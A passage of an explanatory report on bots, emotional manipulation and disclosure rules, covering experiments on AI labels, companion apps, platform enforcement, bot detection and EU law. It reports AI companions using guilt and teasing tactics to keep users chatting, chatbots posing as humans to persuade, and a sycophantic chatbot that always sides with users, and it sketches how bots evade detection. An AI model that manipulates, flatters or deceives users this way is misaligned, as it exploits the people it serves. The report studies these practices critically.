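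The software's mistakes are probably not random. A person who posts about one cause all day can look automated, and may also be furious. If the software counts such people as bots, some of those who "replied to a bot" had argued with an angry human, and their later gloom is not evidence about the effect of automation. Random mistakes would instead make a real effect look smaller, because they would mix humans with bots.

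Sentiment scores are also an unreliable measure of feeling, because readers and software often misjudge what a writer felt, as tests by Bagdon and colleagues showed. For example, an activist who tweets about floods and deaths may get a negative score while feeling hopeful about the movement. None of these studies asked people who had encountered a bot how they felt.

The data are also old. They date from 2014 to 2022, before modern language models were in wide use, and a bot that can hold a conversation might affect people more. In the companion-app experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a program's replies made users angry, but Kalla's eight-week trial found that a chatbot's hidden persuasion hardly changed people's opinions. Older studies may underestimate how much today's bots can change people's feelings, but nobody has measured by how much.

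### How a tiny effect adds up

Facebook's experiment is a poor guide to the size of a bot's effect, because the company controlled much more of the feed than a bot operator does. A user whose feed lost half its positive posts lost nearly a quarter of all posts. If the effect were proportional, an operator whose messages filled 1% of a feed would change about one word in 23,000. Very hostile posts may have a larger effect. The 11 extra posts a day in the experiment on X were about 7% of what the average participant saw, yet they raised anger by five points at that moment.

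Even a tiny average effect can produce a large total. Suppose that 100 million people each write 50 words a day, and that something increases their use of negative words by 0.04 percentage points, the smallest of Facebook's shifts. Together they write

100,000,000 × 50 × 0.0004 = 2,000,000

more negative words every day. Each person writes an extra 0.02, or one negative word every 50 days. Kramer and colleagues defended the importance of their results in much the same way. At Facebook's size in early 2013, they wrote, even an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

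The experiment measured people's words and did not test whether their moods changed. But suppose that 10% of people feel bad enough to count as distressed, and that everyone's mood drops by 0.02 of a standard deviation. If moods follow a bell curve, the distressed share would rise to about 10.35%, which is 350,000 more people out of 100 million. A health minister might reasonably worry about that increase, but each of those people would already have been very close to the threshold and crossed it because of a change too small to notice.

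The same average could also be consistent with serious harm. If one person in 50 dropped by a whole standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would still be 0.02, but 2 million people would feel much worse. The average alone doesn't show which of these cases occurred, or whether the same messages cheered some people up.

People who judge actions by their results can count a small change spread over millions as a real harm, if it is a change in mood and not only in wording. People who would restrict speech only when it does definite harm need to know who was harmed, which they can't learn from an average.

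### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups, so that their own choices didn't affect whether they met a bot. Undisclosed bots would send infuriating replies to the first group and neutral replies to the second, and would leave the third alone. Researchers would know which accounts were automated, and would ask people about their mood instead of relying on sentiment scores. They would ask several times a day for some weeks, and again a month after the bots stopped. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of infuriating replies from the effect of getting any reply at all.

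The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, with one measurement per person and the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs roughly

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

people. An effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group, and an effect of 0.02 about 39,000. At 0.001, each group would need almost 16 million. Asking each person many times reduces these numbers, but the smallest effects would probably remain within reach only of a large platform.

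The experiment is ethically difficult because, if the bots work, it will make people irritable or gloomy for weeks. Some participants may already be unwell, and researchers cannot always identify them in advance. Volunteers who know that bots may approach them will be suspicious of everyone, which could weaken the effect. If researchers don't tell participants about the bots, they repeat what people objected to in the Facebook and Zurich experiments. Public replies would also reach bystanders who never agreed to take part.

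Removing bots would be safer than adding them, because nobody would see anything worse than their usual feed. Volunteers could install an extension like the one that Piccardi and colleagues used, knowing that it might hide some posts but not which ones. The extension would hide everything from suspected bots for a random half of the volunteers, and both halves would report their moods. The trial would depend on detection software, and it would miss the influence of bots that push human posts up the rankings. It also could not test a bot that secretly cheers up lonely people. Researchers could try that on volunteers at less risk, but the volunteers would have to agree beforehand that some of the friendly strangers they met might not be human.

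## Does telling people that it is a bot solve the problem?

Most rules about bots rely on disclosure, which is meant to let people decide whether to deal with an automated account and to make those who do harder to influence. For people who object to bots as manipulation, the chance to decide matters even if the label doesn't change how the bot affects anyone's feelings. People who judge bots by their results need to know whether the label weakens their influence, which experiments can test.

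### A declared bot on Reddit

Most experiments on labels use paid volunteers. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* tested a bot label on Reddit users who did not know they were taking part. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave users a badge worth one dollar and a private message. Software sent every award, but some came from an account that looked like an ordinary person's, and others from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message either praised the recipient's reasoning, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the recipient's post had won a lottery. These combinations made eight groups, and a ninth group received nothing. The 2,442 observations came from 12 forums on everyday advice and general knowledge, with 263 to 275 in each group.

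People were more likely to write back to the apparent human than to the bot, usually to say thanks. Too few answered the bot for the researchers to compare its four messages. Neither sender's awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. People who had won the bot's lottery posted less, wrote fewer words and used less positive language than those who had received nothing. The language result is a sentiment score covering only the 545 users (50 to 68 per group) who had written at least 50 words both before and after.

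These negative effects may be due to chance. The researchers had planned to correct for the number of tests they ran, but reported uncorrected results. They compared eight awards with no award on nine measures, which makes 72 tests. Even if the awards had no effect at all, about

72 × 0.05 = 3.6

tests would pass the usual threshold for significance, and four did. The fourth was a rise in votes for people whose moral integrity the apparent human had praised. The gap in replies is easier to believe, because most people see little point in thanking software.

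In this experiment, disclosure affected whether people started a conversation. It could hardly have weakened the awards' other effects, because even awards that appeared to come from a human had almost none.

### Does a label spoil the comfort?

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation, then sent each of them a reply written by a human or an AI and labelled, truly or falsely, as one or the other. People felt more heard by the replies that AI had written, but less heard when a reply was labelled as AI-written, according to the summary in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). In a later experiment, in which AI wrote every reply, people also rated a reply as less empathetic if they thought it came from an AI.

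Where researchers have measured it, labelling advice as AI-written lowers its ratings modestly. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as more empathic when it was credited to a human than when it was credited to an AI (d = 0.27). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. Advice credited to a human and an AI together was rated no higher than advice credited to an AI alone.

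Newer studies have found a smaller penalty for labelling a reply as AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 1,141 people in two experiments rated relationship advice, and there was only limited evidence that an AI label lowered their ratings. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outsiders rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew who had written each. But people judging advice meant for somebody else may not react as a person in distress would.

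In three of their studies, Wenger and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then pick a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were true. People chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but when they chose the AI, its replies made them feel more comforted, cared for and validated. The gap was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale in the second study and 0.21 in the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders or from other writers whom raters had judged highly empathetic.

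In these studies, people rated AI replies only if they had chosen to read one. They gave their ratings straight after reading, so the studies did not measure lasting changes in mood. The findings still weaken the case for secrecy, because they show that openly labelled replies can comfort people. Many people also prefer a human even though the AI's replies might comfort them more, and they cannot act on that preference if the bot is undisclosed.

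### Does a label make a bot less persuasive?

Experiments on persuasion are larger, but they measure opinions, not moods. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was attributed to an expert AI, attributed to a human expert or left unlabelled. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved about one point less than those who saw the human label, a gap that could easily be chance. Older people, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

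In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an expert. However, the disguise was imperfect. Of the people told it was an expert, only 45% clearly described it as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI.

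*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate disguise and got a different result. Its 554 participants were hostile to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Some debated the theory with a declared AI, and others with the same chatbot posing as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, with deliberate delays and spelling mistakes. The declared AI reduced confidence in the theory by 7.9 points and the supposed human by 13.8 points, compared with a control group that chatted about the fire service.

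That is the best evidence here that hiding a bot makes it more influential, but the true effect may be smaller. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those left in that group may have been more trusting. They also made the chatbot less polite in both groups so that it would sound human, which may have seemed odd to people who were told it was an AI.

The conflicting results make more sense if a label matters mainly when a message's effect depends on who sent it. Gallegos and colleagues expect labeling to carry a larger penalty for messages that sound more human. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people also pay more attention to the source when a subject affects them personally, such as health.

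### Do people cooperate less with a declared bot?

The classic test uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds against a human or a bot. They told half the players the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

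People cooperated with the bots 46% of the time, compared with 41% for human partners. But telling people that their partner was a bot cut cooperation by about ten percentage points, which removed the bots' advantage, and the prejudice persisted through 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but that did not help either.

More recent evidence suggests that the prejudice is not universal. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a group's behavior predicted cooperation, while the label on a partner did not. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was the most common pattern whether the partner was labeled human or AI. Participants received only anonymous, combined feedback about their group, which may have made any one partner's identity less important. Neither study measured feelings.

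### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps show what emotional pressure can do when users know that they are talking to software. De Freitas and colleagues tested how these apps respond to a goodbye and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, used in 34% of those replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), or described holding the user back (13%). A few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

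The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz used such tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 27% and Chai in 14%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The overall average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The replies came after only four exchanges of messages, so the tactics were not limited to users who had become attached.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to an AI companion called Jessie and then send a prewritten goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

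| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
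| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Begging, the tactic closest to a guilt trip, kept people 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. Anger explained some of the extra messages, and many people were being polite, but guilt was not why they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. People answered courteously in 43% of them and repeated that they wanted to go in 75%.

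The researchers had expected little guilt after one short conversation with a stranger. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel much more guilt. The study measured emotions right after the reply, not lasting moods.

The teasing hint kept people longest and did not make readers want to quit the app more. A company that drops only the tactics its customers dislike would therefore keep the most effective one. Labeling the bot as a bot does little to counter this tactic, because people can be curious about an unfinished remark, or polite when they leave, without believing they are talking to a person.

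### What a label does in the four test cases

Labelling a bot that is meant to anger a political group stops it from passing as a fellow supporter, and may also soften people's reactions. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* cites Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2020), who found that people in an investment game felt less anger and gratitude about a bot's decisions than about a human's. But none of the experiments compared labelled and unlabelled bots designed to provoke a political group. If a bot's post reports something infuriating about the other side, members may get just as angry even if they know a bot posted it. A label also wouldn't reach people who, as in the swimming-pool example, see only the human posts that bots have pushed up their feeds.

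Labeling a bot that cheers up lonely users achieves most of what supporters of labels want. It corrects the false belief that a person noticed and cared, and lets users look for human company instead. Users may lose some comfort, but the evidence suggests that much of it would remain. Those who refuse to talk to software would lose all of it, but that is their decision.

In the app with fake messages, a clear label on the message from a non-existent admirer would ruin the trick, because few people would pay to read a love letter from software. Disclosure in the terms of service would not have that effect. The app could still tease users openly, with a cartoon mascot that has a secret to tell, and the companion experiments suggest that this would work on some of them.

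People who use a companion bot that makes them feel guilty for leaving already know that it is a bot, so they could choose not to start a conversation. But the label does not help them end one. If any disclosure could help with that, it would have to tell them why the bot is pleading with them to stay.

### Wording, timing and repetition

There is good evidence that telling people a bot's purpose can work where telling them only that it is a bot fails. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout, saying that the chatbot was an AI. For a third group, the card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide this aim, and it quoted some of those instructions.

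Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the statement of purpose. People who read the statement of purpose argued back more in their heads and rated the chatbot colder and more manipulative. They did not report significantly more anger, which was low in every group.

The plain AI label failed because people already knew they had talked to an AI. At least 98% of every group knew this, including the group that saw no label. The experiment therefore shows that reminding people who already know is useless, but not that the same label would be useless on a bot that they would otherwise take for a human.

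Other warnings can also change how people see a chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after a warning that it was politically biased. The stronger version of the warning lowered ratings by 0.31 standard deviations.

A warning may work less well when the influence is emotional. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less. But they felt just as understood and cared for, and the warning did not reliably change how sure they were that they were right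 or how willing they were to make amends.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card named the exact opinion that the chatbot would push, while the banner about flattery was general, and people may have assumed that it applied to others. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which their warnings did not change. A companion bot's plea not to leave is probably more like flattery than like an argument about policy. If so, telling users that the plea is there to keep them talking might lower their opinion of the company without making them leave any sooner. None of these experiments tested such a warning.

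The timing of a label matters most when the aim is to give people a choice. They can decline the conversation if they see the label before the first message, but a later one can only correct a mistake. The dispute over Koko was also partly about when users learned of the AI's role. Laboratory studies are poor at measuring how many people would walk away. Only five of the 1,025 people who reached Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's cards gave up while reading one, but the participants were paid and then had to send at least two messages. With a companion app, the pressure comes at the end of a chat, perhaps months after the user read a notice at sign-up. A reminder of the app's purpose beside the button that ends the chat would be better placed, though researchers have yet to compare it with a sign-up notice.

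Repeating a label has not helped when people already know what it says. The AI banners in both experiments stayed on screen for the whole conversation and made no difference. People did notice them, since 98% of those who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label remembered it. A busy forum is different because new readers arrive all the time and most of them won't see a single notice on the bot's profile, so each post needs its own label.

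Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even a statement of purpose may lose its effect as people get used to it. Such a statement also depends on the operator's honesty. A company could describe a companion bot that pleads with users as "designed to support you", so they want these statements to be binding and open to audit.

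## What platforms require of bots, and whether they enforce it

X comes closer than Reddit or Meta to asking operators what a bot is for. Its developer checklist includes whether an app's "purpose and behavior" are clear to users. X's firm requirements are narrower. Operators must turn on an "Automated" label, say in the profile that the account is a bot and who runs it, and link it to an account that a human manages. They don't have to disclose how they want the bot to make people feel.

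### The rules in late 2026

| Platform | Are automated accounts allowed? | Who labels them? | What counts as deception? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes, through X's official interface | The operator | Posing as a human or hiding that an account is a bot | Loss of visibility in search, or suspension |
| Reddit | Yes | Reddit, for accounts that developers register or that it identifies itself | Running a bot without the label | Restrictions or a ban |
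| Facebook and Instagram | Yes, through authorised routes | Nobody, under Meta's rules on deception and account integrity | Using fake accounts to mislead people about who or where the operator is | Removal of the accounts and pages |
| TikTok | Not for spam or through unauthorised automation | Creators must label realistic AI-made content, whoever or whatever posts it | Fake accounts and fake engagement | Removal |
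| Mastodon | Each server decides | The operator can tick a box that marks the profile as automated | Each server decides | Limits or suspension by the server's moderators |

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, also restrict what a labelled bot may do. Such a bot may reply only to people who have contacted it or clearly asked to hear from it, and only once per interaction, and it must stop when they tell it to. A bot that writes its replies with AI needs X's written approval first. X also bans automated likes and any automation meant to influence trending topics. In the swimming-pool example, the bots that liked the resident's angry post would have broken X's rules even if they had all been labelled.

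Twitter's bot label was voluntary when it began. Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it* pointed out at the time that owners of bad bots could leave them unlabelled. X now requires the label but still relies on operators to switch it on.

For a long time Reddit let operators decide whether to disclose that an account was a bot. Many put "bot" in the username, as with RemindMeBot, but others gave their bots ordinary names. On 25 March 2026 chief executive Steve Huffman announced that bots would have to be labelled, in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Since 31 March the profiles of permitted bots have carried the label "App", or "Developer Platform App" if they run on Reddit's own tools (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Reddit also asks people to keep separate accounts for automation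 and personal use. Bots that it finds without the label face restrictions and possible bans, according to Social Media Today.

The rules of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, focus more on false identity than on automation. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy bans using fake accounts, pages or groups to deceive people about the identity or origin of whoever is behind them. The policy describes the offence as the work of a network under common control, which fits an operator with 300 accounts posing as parents better than a single bot that befriends lonely people. Earlier versions also banned deceiving users about an entity's purpose or the popularity of content, but the current one mentions neither. Under its *Account Integrity* policy, Meta may ask for more information about an account that someone runs by script outside the authorised routes.

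X's automation rules and these two Meta policies do not mention users' emotions. The closest guidance is a tip from X, which suggests that developers ask "Would a user be happy with this experience?" and reconsider if the answer is no. X also forbids automation that incites abuse or harassment. That rule would cover some of the bots that anger political groups, but not one that stays polite and posts only infuriating news.

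The rules therefore treat a bot that cheers up lonely users much like one that enrages a political group, because neither is disclosed as a bot. They hardly apply to the other two test cases, a dating app that invents admirers and a companion app that pleads with its users, because both apps run their own bots and there is no separate platform to enforce rules against the operator. On X, a labelled companion bot could probably answer "goodnight" with a plea to stay, because the user wrote first, but it could not send more messages once the conversation had ended.

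### Labels on bots and labels on AI-made content

Several changes in the second half of 2026 concern AI-made content and are easy to mistake for rules about bots. A bot label shows that software runs an account, while a content label shows how a video, picture or voice was made. The two don't always coincide, because a person can post AI-made videos by hand and a bot can repost human writing.

Instagram's change of 31 August falls between the two, because it labels a whole profile based on the person shown there. According to Net Influencer, Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and applied it to profiles whose featured person "was generated or substantially created with AI". It also stopped recommending profiles in places such as Reels and Explore if they should have the label but don't. Instagram notifies the owners, who can recover their reach by adding the label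 or winning an appeal. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* notes that creators don't need the label just because they use AI tools. Bell (2026) points out in *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account* that the demotion doesn't extend to other low-quality AI content.

MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that, according to Instagram, people dislike finding out that a profile that seems human features an AI-generated person. People who discover an undisclosed bot have much the same complaint, but Instagram's rule depends on whether the person pictured is AI-generated. It therefore doesn't require this label on a bot's profile that uses a stolen photograph of a real woman, but does require it on the profile of an AI-generated model when a human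 writes all the messages.

X's test and Facebook's new limits apply to individual posts. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes labels that X showed at an industry event in New York in November. Software flags posts as made with AI, and each label gives how the creator used AI and why the software flagged the post. Creators can dispute the result, and X can use their responses to train the system.

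Facebook announced on 2 December that it would stop recommending posts with realistic AI-made visuals or audio if their creators had not labelled them. Creators can add the label or ask for a review. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook restricts the whole profile or page of creators who repeatedly fail to label such posts. Meta's examples of content that needs a label are all video or audio, so a bot that posts angry text comments under a news story could comply with the labelling rule without disclosing anything.

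Reddit lets each community set its own standards for AI-written text, while the company itself focuses on whether a person is behind the account.

### Asking suspected bots to prove they are human

In October X added what it calls a liveness check. When an account behaves like a bot, X asks its owner to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). X will soon also accept a wave of the hand in front of the camera. Reddit may also ask the owner of a suspicious account to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict accounts that fail. Huffman said such requests would be rare. Reddit is considering passkeys, biometric checks and government identity documents, and prefers outside services that would not tell it who the user is.

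These checks show only that a person was present at one moment, so an operator with one bot could record a selfie and then let the software write the posts. An operator with 300 bots would have to pass up to 300 checks, which is more work, and more expensive if they have to pay other people to appear on camera. The checks should therefore hinder large networks more than single bots. That may help against fake majorities, but it does less to protect a lonely person who confides in a bot posing as a friend.

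### Buying fake engagement to see what platforms remove

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has tested platforms' enforcement since 2019 by buying fake engagement and tracking what happens to it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round. The researchers set up 28 false accounts on seven platforms between September and November 2025, published 126 non-political posts from them, and paid commercial sellers for followers, likes, comments, shares and views. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the orders.

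The team checked how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and how many of the fake accounts remained after five. They then reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform and checked again five days later.

| Platform | Price of one fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed | Reported accounts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 57% | 2.5% |
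| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 44% | More than on X, less than on Bluesky |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 21% | Nearly 25% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 16% | More than on X, less than on Bluesky |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 17% or 32% | More than on X, less than on Bluesky |
| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 | 96% | 30% | 2% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 0% | Second highest, after Facebook |

TikTok has two engagement figures because the text and the table of the published results differ. The total cost is also uncertain, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 both for the ordinary purchases and for a separate test with advertisements. Either way, manipulation was cheap. At these prices, the 300 accounts in the swimming-pool example would cost about €4 on X and €26 on Facebook, and €10 would buy 156,000 fake views on X.

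Enforcement has improved, with the platforms removing 50% of the fake accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024. But an account's likes and comments can remain after it is removed. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts but none of the engagement. Removal can also come too late. Sellers delivered about three-quarters of their orders within 72 hours, and feeds rank posts mainly while they are new, so if a platform removes fake likes three weeks later, most of the post's viewers have already seen it.

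The low response to reports looks worse than it is, because the team could report only accounts that were still there after five weeks. On X, those were the 18% that X's own systems had missed, and probably the hardest to recognise. Platforms also have to allow for malicious reports. Even so, a user who reports a bot has little reason to expect the platform to remove it.

The clearest sign that platforms could do more came from TikTok. After the researchers showed the company a sample of the manipulated posts, the fake activity disappeared from those posts but stayed on the ones they had not shown it.

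The test measured how much bought engagement stayed online, not how anyone felt. Most of the bots were crude ones that liked, followed and posted in bulk. The test is therefore weak evidence of how platforms would deal with a bot that holds careful conversations with lonely people.

In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), a University of Notre Dame team led by Kristina Radivojevic tried to get one harmless bot onto each of eight platforms. The team used AI models to generate text and images, and a program that controls a web browser, to have each bot publish a post that amounted to the word "test". The team eventually got a bot to post on all eight. Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads were the hardest, with three suspensions before a fourth attempt succeeded. TikTok slowed the team down with frequent CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from software. Reddit, Mastodon and X presented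 no real obstacle.

The study shows how easily a bot can get onto a platform but not how long an active one would last, because one bot that posts one harmless word gives the platform almost nothing to detect. The study also predates Reddit's labels and X's liveness check. A year later, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues repeated part of the test by trying to create accounts automatically. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. The team succeeded on TikTok and YouTube without encountering a CAPTCHA, and on X and Instagram by using a CAPTCHA-solving service.

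### How platforms find bots

Detection software first checks how an account posts. An account that posts every ten minutes through the night is probably automated, which is why the Danish team behind the friendly hashtags gave its bots a sleep-wake cycle. The software also looks for coordination, such as a hundred accounts that like the same posts within minutes, follow one another and repeat the same phrases. It also considers an account's age and the phone number used to open it, though operators can rent phone numbers for a few cents. None of these signals proves much alone, but if together they give an account a high enough score, the platform may remove it or demand a human check.

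Language models make bots harder to detect from their writing, because accounts no longer need to repeat one another's phrases. For the Riga team, Cyabra, which sells detection software, compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with those from 2024 and 2025. The older accounts mostly interacted with one another and relied on hashtags and a high volume of posts. The newer ones post less and write relevant comments under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians, so they are connected to real people much as ordinary users are.

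Cyabra's example is the online discussion of Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025. The company classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as fake, and found that these profiles shifted blame away from Russia and undermined trust in Polish leaders. Analysts checked the findings by hand, but nobody outside Cyabra knows which profiles were really fake, and the company benefits if customers think the problem is serious. If the new bots are as convincing as Cyabra believes, some of the profiles it counted as fake may have belonged to real Poles who were angry. The analysis covered what the accounts posted and did not measure how the posts made readers feel.

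Posting less also gives detection software less data. Ng recommends judging an account on at least 20 tweets or ten days' worth. A bot that writes three careful comments a week takes nearly seven weeks to reach 20, and writes only about four in ten days.

Three hundred accounts that like a post at the same moment are suspicious however well they write, and so are accounts registered with phone numbers from the same supplier. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend looking at timing, the relationships between accounts and whole conversations instead of single posts. That should work against an operator who runs many accounts, but less well against a bot that works alone and talks to one person at a time.

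### When the software flags a human

Even accurate software can flag many humans, because there are usually far more humans than bots to make mistakes about. Let b be the share of accounts that are bots, s the share of bots that the software catches, and f the share of humans that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flagged accounts that are human = (1 − b)f ÷ [(1 − b)f + bs]

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 5% are bots, and its software catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the humans. It flags 4.5 million bots and 950,000 humans, so about 17% of the flagged accounts belong to people. If only 1% of accounts are bots, that figure rises to 52%, even though the software is no worse. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any search for something rare. The platform can flag fewer people by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then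 miss more bots, and this trade-off gets harder as bots come to resemble people.

The harm from wrongly flagging a user depends on what the platform does next. Someone whom X wrongly suspects of being a bot can keep their account by waving at a camera, but this gives X a video of their face. Someone who has good reason to stay anonymous, or no suitable phone, may lose the account. If Instagram mistakes a real creator for an AI-generated person, the creator keeps the profile but loses new viewers until an appeal succeeds. Instagram admits that its detection can be wrong.

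That makes the quality of appeals important. Instagram directs creators to its Account Status tool to check whether the platform has stopped recommending them. Carolina Are surveyed 100 pole-dancing creators, a group whose posts Instagram has wrongly hidden in the past, about the tool. Many said it showed that their content could not be recommended but not why, or how to fix it, according to LSE. The survey was not about bots, and these creators had more reason than most to complain. But a person accused of being a bot needs that information too, since otherwise they can only guess which of their habits looked automatic.

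Outsiders cannot easily check how well platforms enforce their bot rules. During the Riga test, X published no update to its enforcement figures, and Meta reported removals of fake accounts for Facebook but not for Instagram. Reddit has said that it removes around 100,000 accounts a day, but this figure does not show how many bots remain or how many of the removed accounts belonged to people.

### Do platforms want to get rid of bots?

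A common explanation for weak enforcement is that platforms profit from bots. Platforms sell advertising based on the size of their audiences, and fake accounts make those audiences look bigger. Some fake accounts also bring in money directly by running advertisements. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought false accounts that were ready to advertise. Their posts got 206,234 views for €130, and the platforms earned money from showing them.

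A case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also suggests that a platform can miss deception while sharing in the proceeds. The Oversight Board (2026) noticed obvious signs of deception around a Facebook page and asked Meta about the accounts behind it. Only then did Meta look into them and disable three for inauthenticity and engagement abuse, which removed the page. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a scheme in which viewers buy tokens from Meta to reward creators. One case is not enough to tell how often Meta acts only after an outside question.

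Platforms also have reasons to limit bots. Advertisers don't want to pay for views by software, and a platform that sells them too many will have to lower its prices. X's head of brand safety presented the company's new AI labels to an audience of advertisers. Reddit depends on people visiting to read what other people think, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said its product "has always been human conversation". Bots also annoy users and cost money to serve.

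A mixture of platforms wanting bots and finding them hard to remove fits the test results better than either explanation alone. Most of the companies tested raised their removal rates between 2024 and 2025, which a company that wanted bots would not have done. But a comparison within Meta suggests that difficulty can't fully explain the bots that remain. When the Riga team bought fake comments for its advertisements, less than 1% of the order arrived on Facebook, while Instagram received more than three times the number ordered. The sellers may have been better at supplying Instagram, but Meta owns both platforms and could presumably learn to do on Instagram what it can do on Facebook.

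These incentives work least well against bots that change how people feel. A fake view is worthless to an advertiser, so the platform has a reason to find it. But when a bot provokes 50 real people into an argument, they stay longer and see more advertisements, and advertisers would see nothing wrong in the figures. The same is true when a bot keeps a lonely woman company every evening. A platform that looked for such bots would be spending money to reduce its own traffic.

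## What the law forbids and requires

Platforms have little commercial reason to look for bots that keep real people angry or comforted, so pressure to do so has to come mainly from the law. Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids secretly changing someone's mood as such. EU law depends mainly on what people then decide and whether it harms them, while American law mostly applies when a sale or a vote is involved. China's newest rules come closer to regulating feelings themselves, but they apply only to services that offer human-like company.

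### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned harmful manipulation outright since 2 February 2025. The original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to harm done to groups and to effects that nobody intended.

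After showing that someone sold or used an AI system, a regulator must establish four more things. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each one but do not bind the courts.

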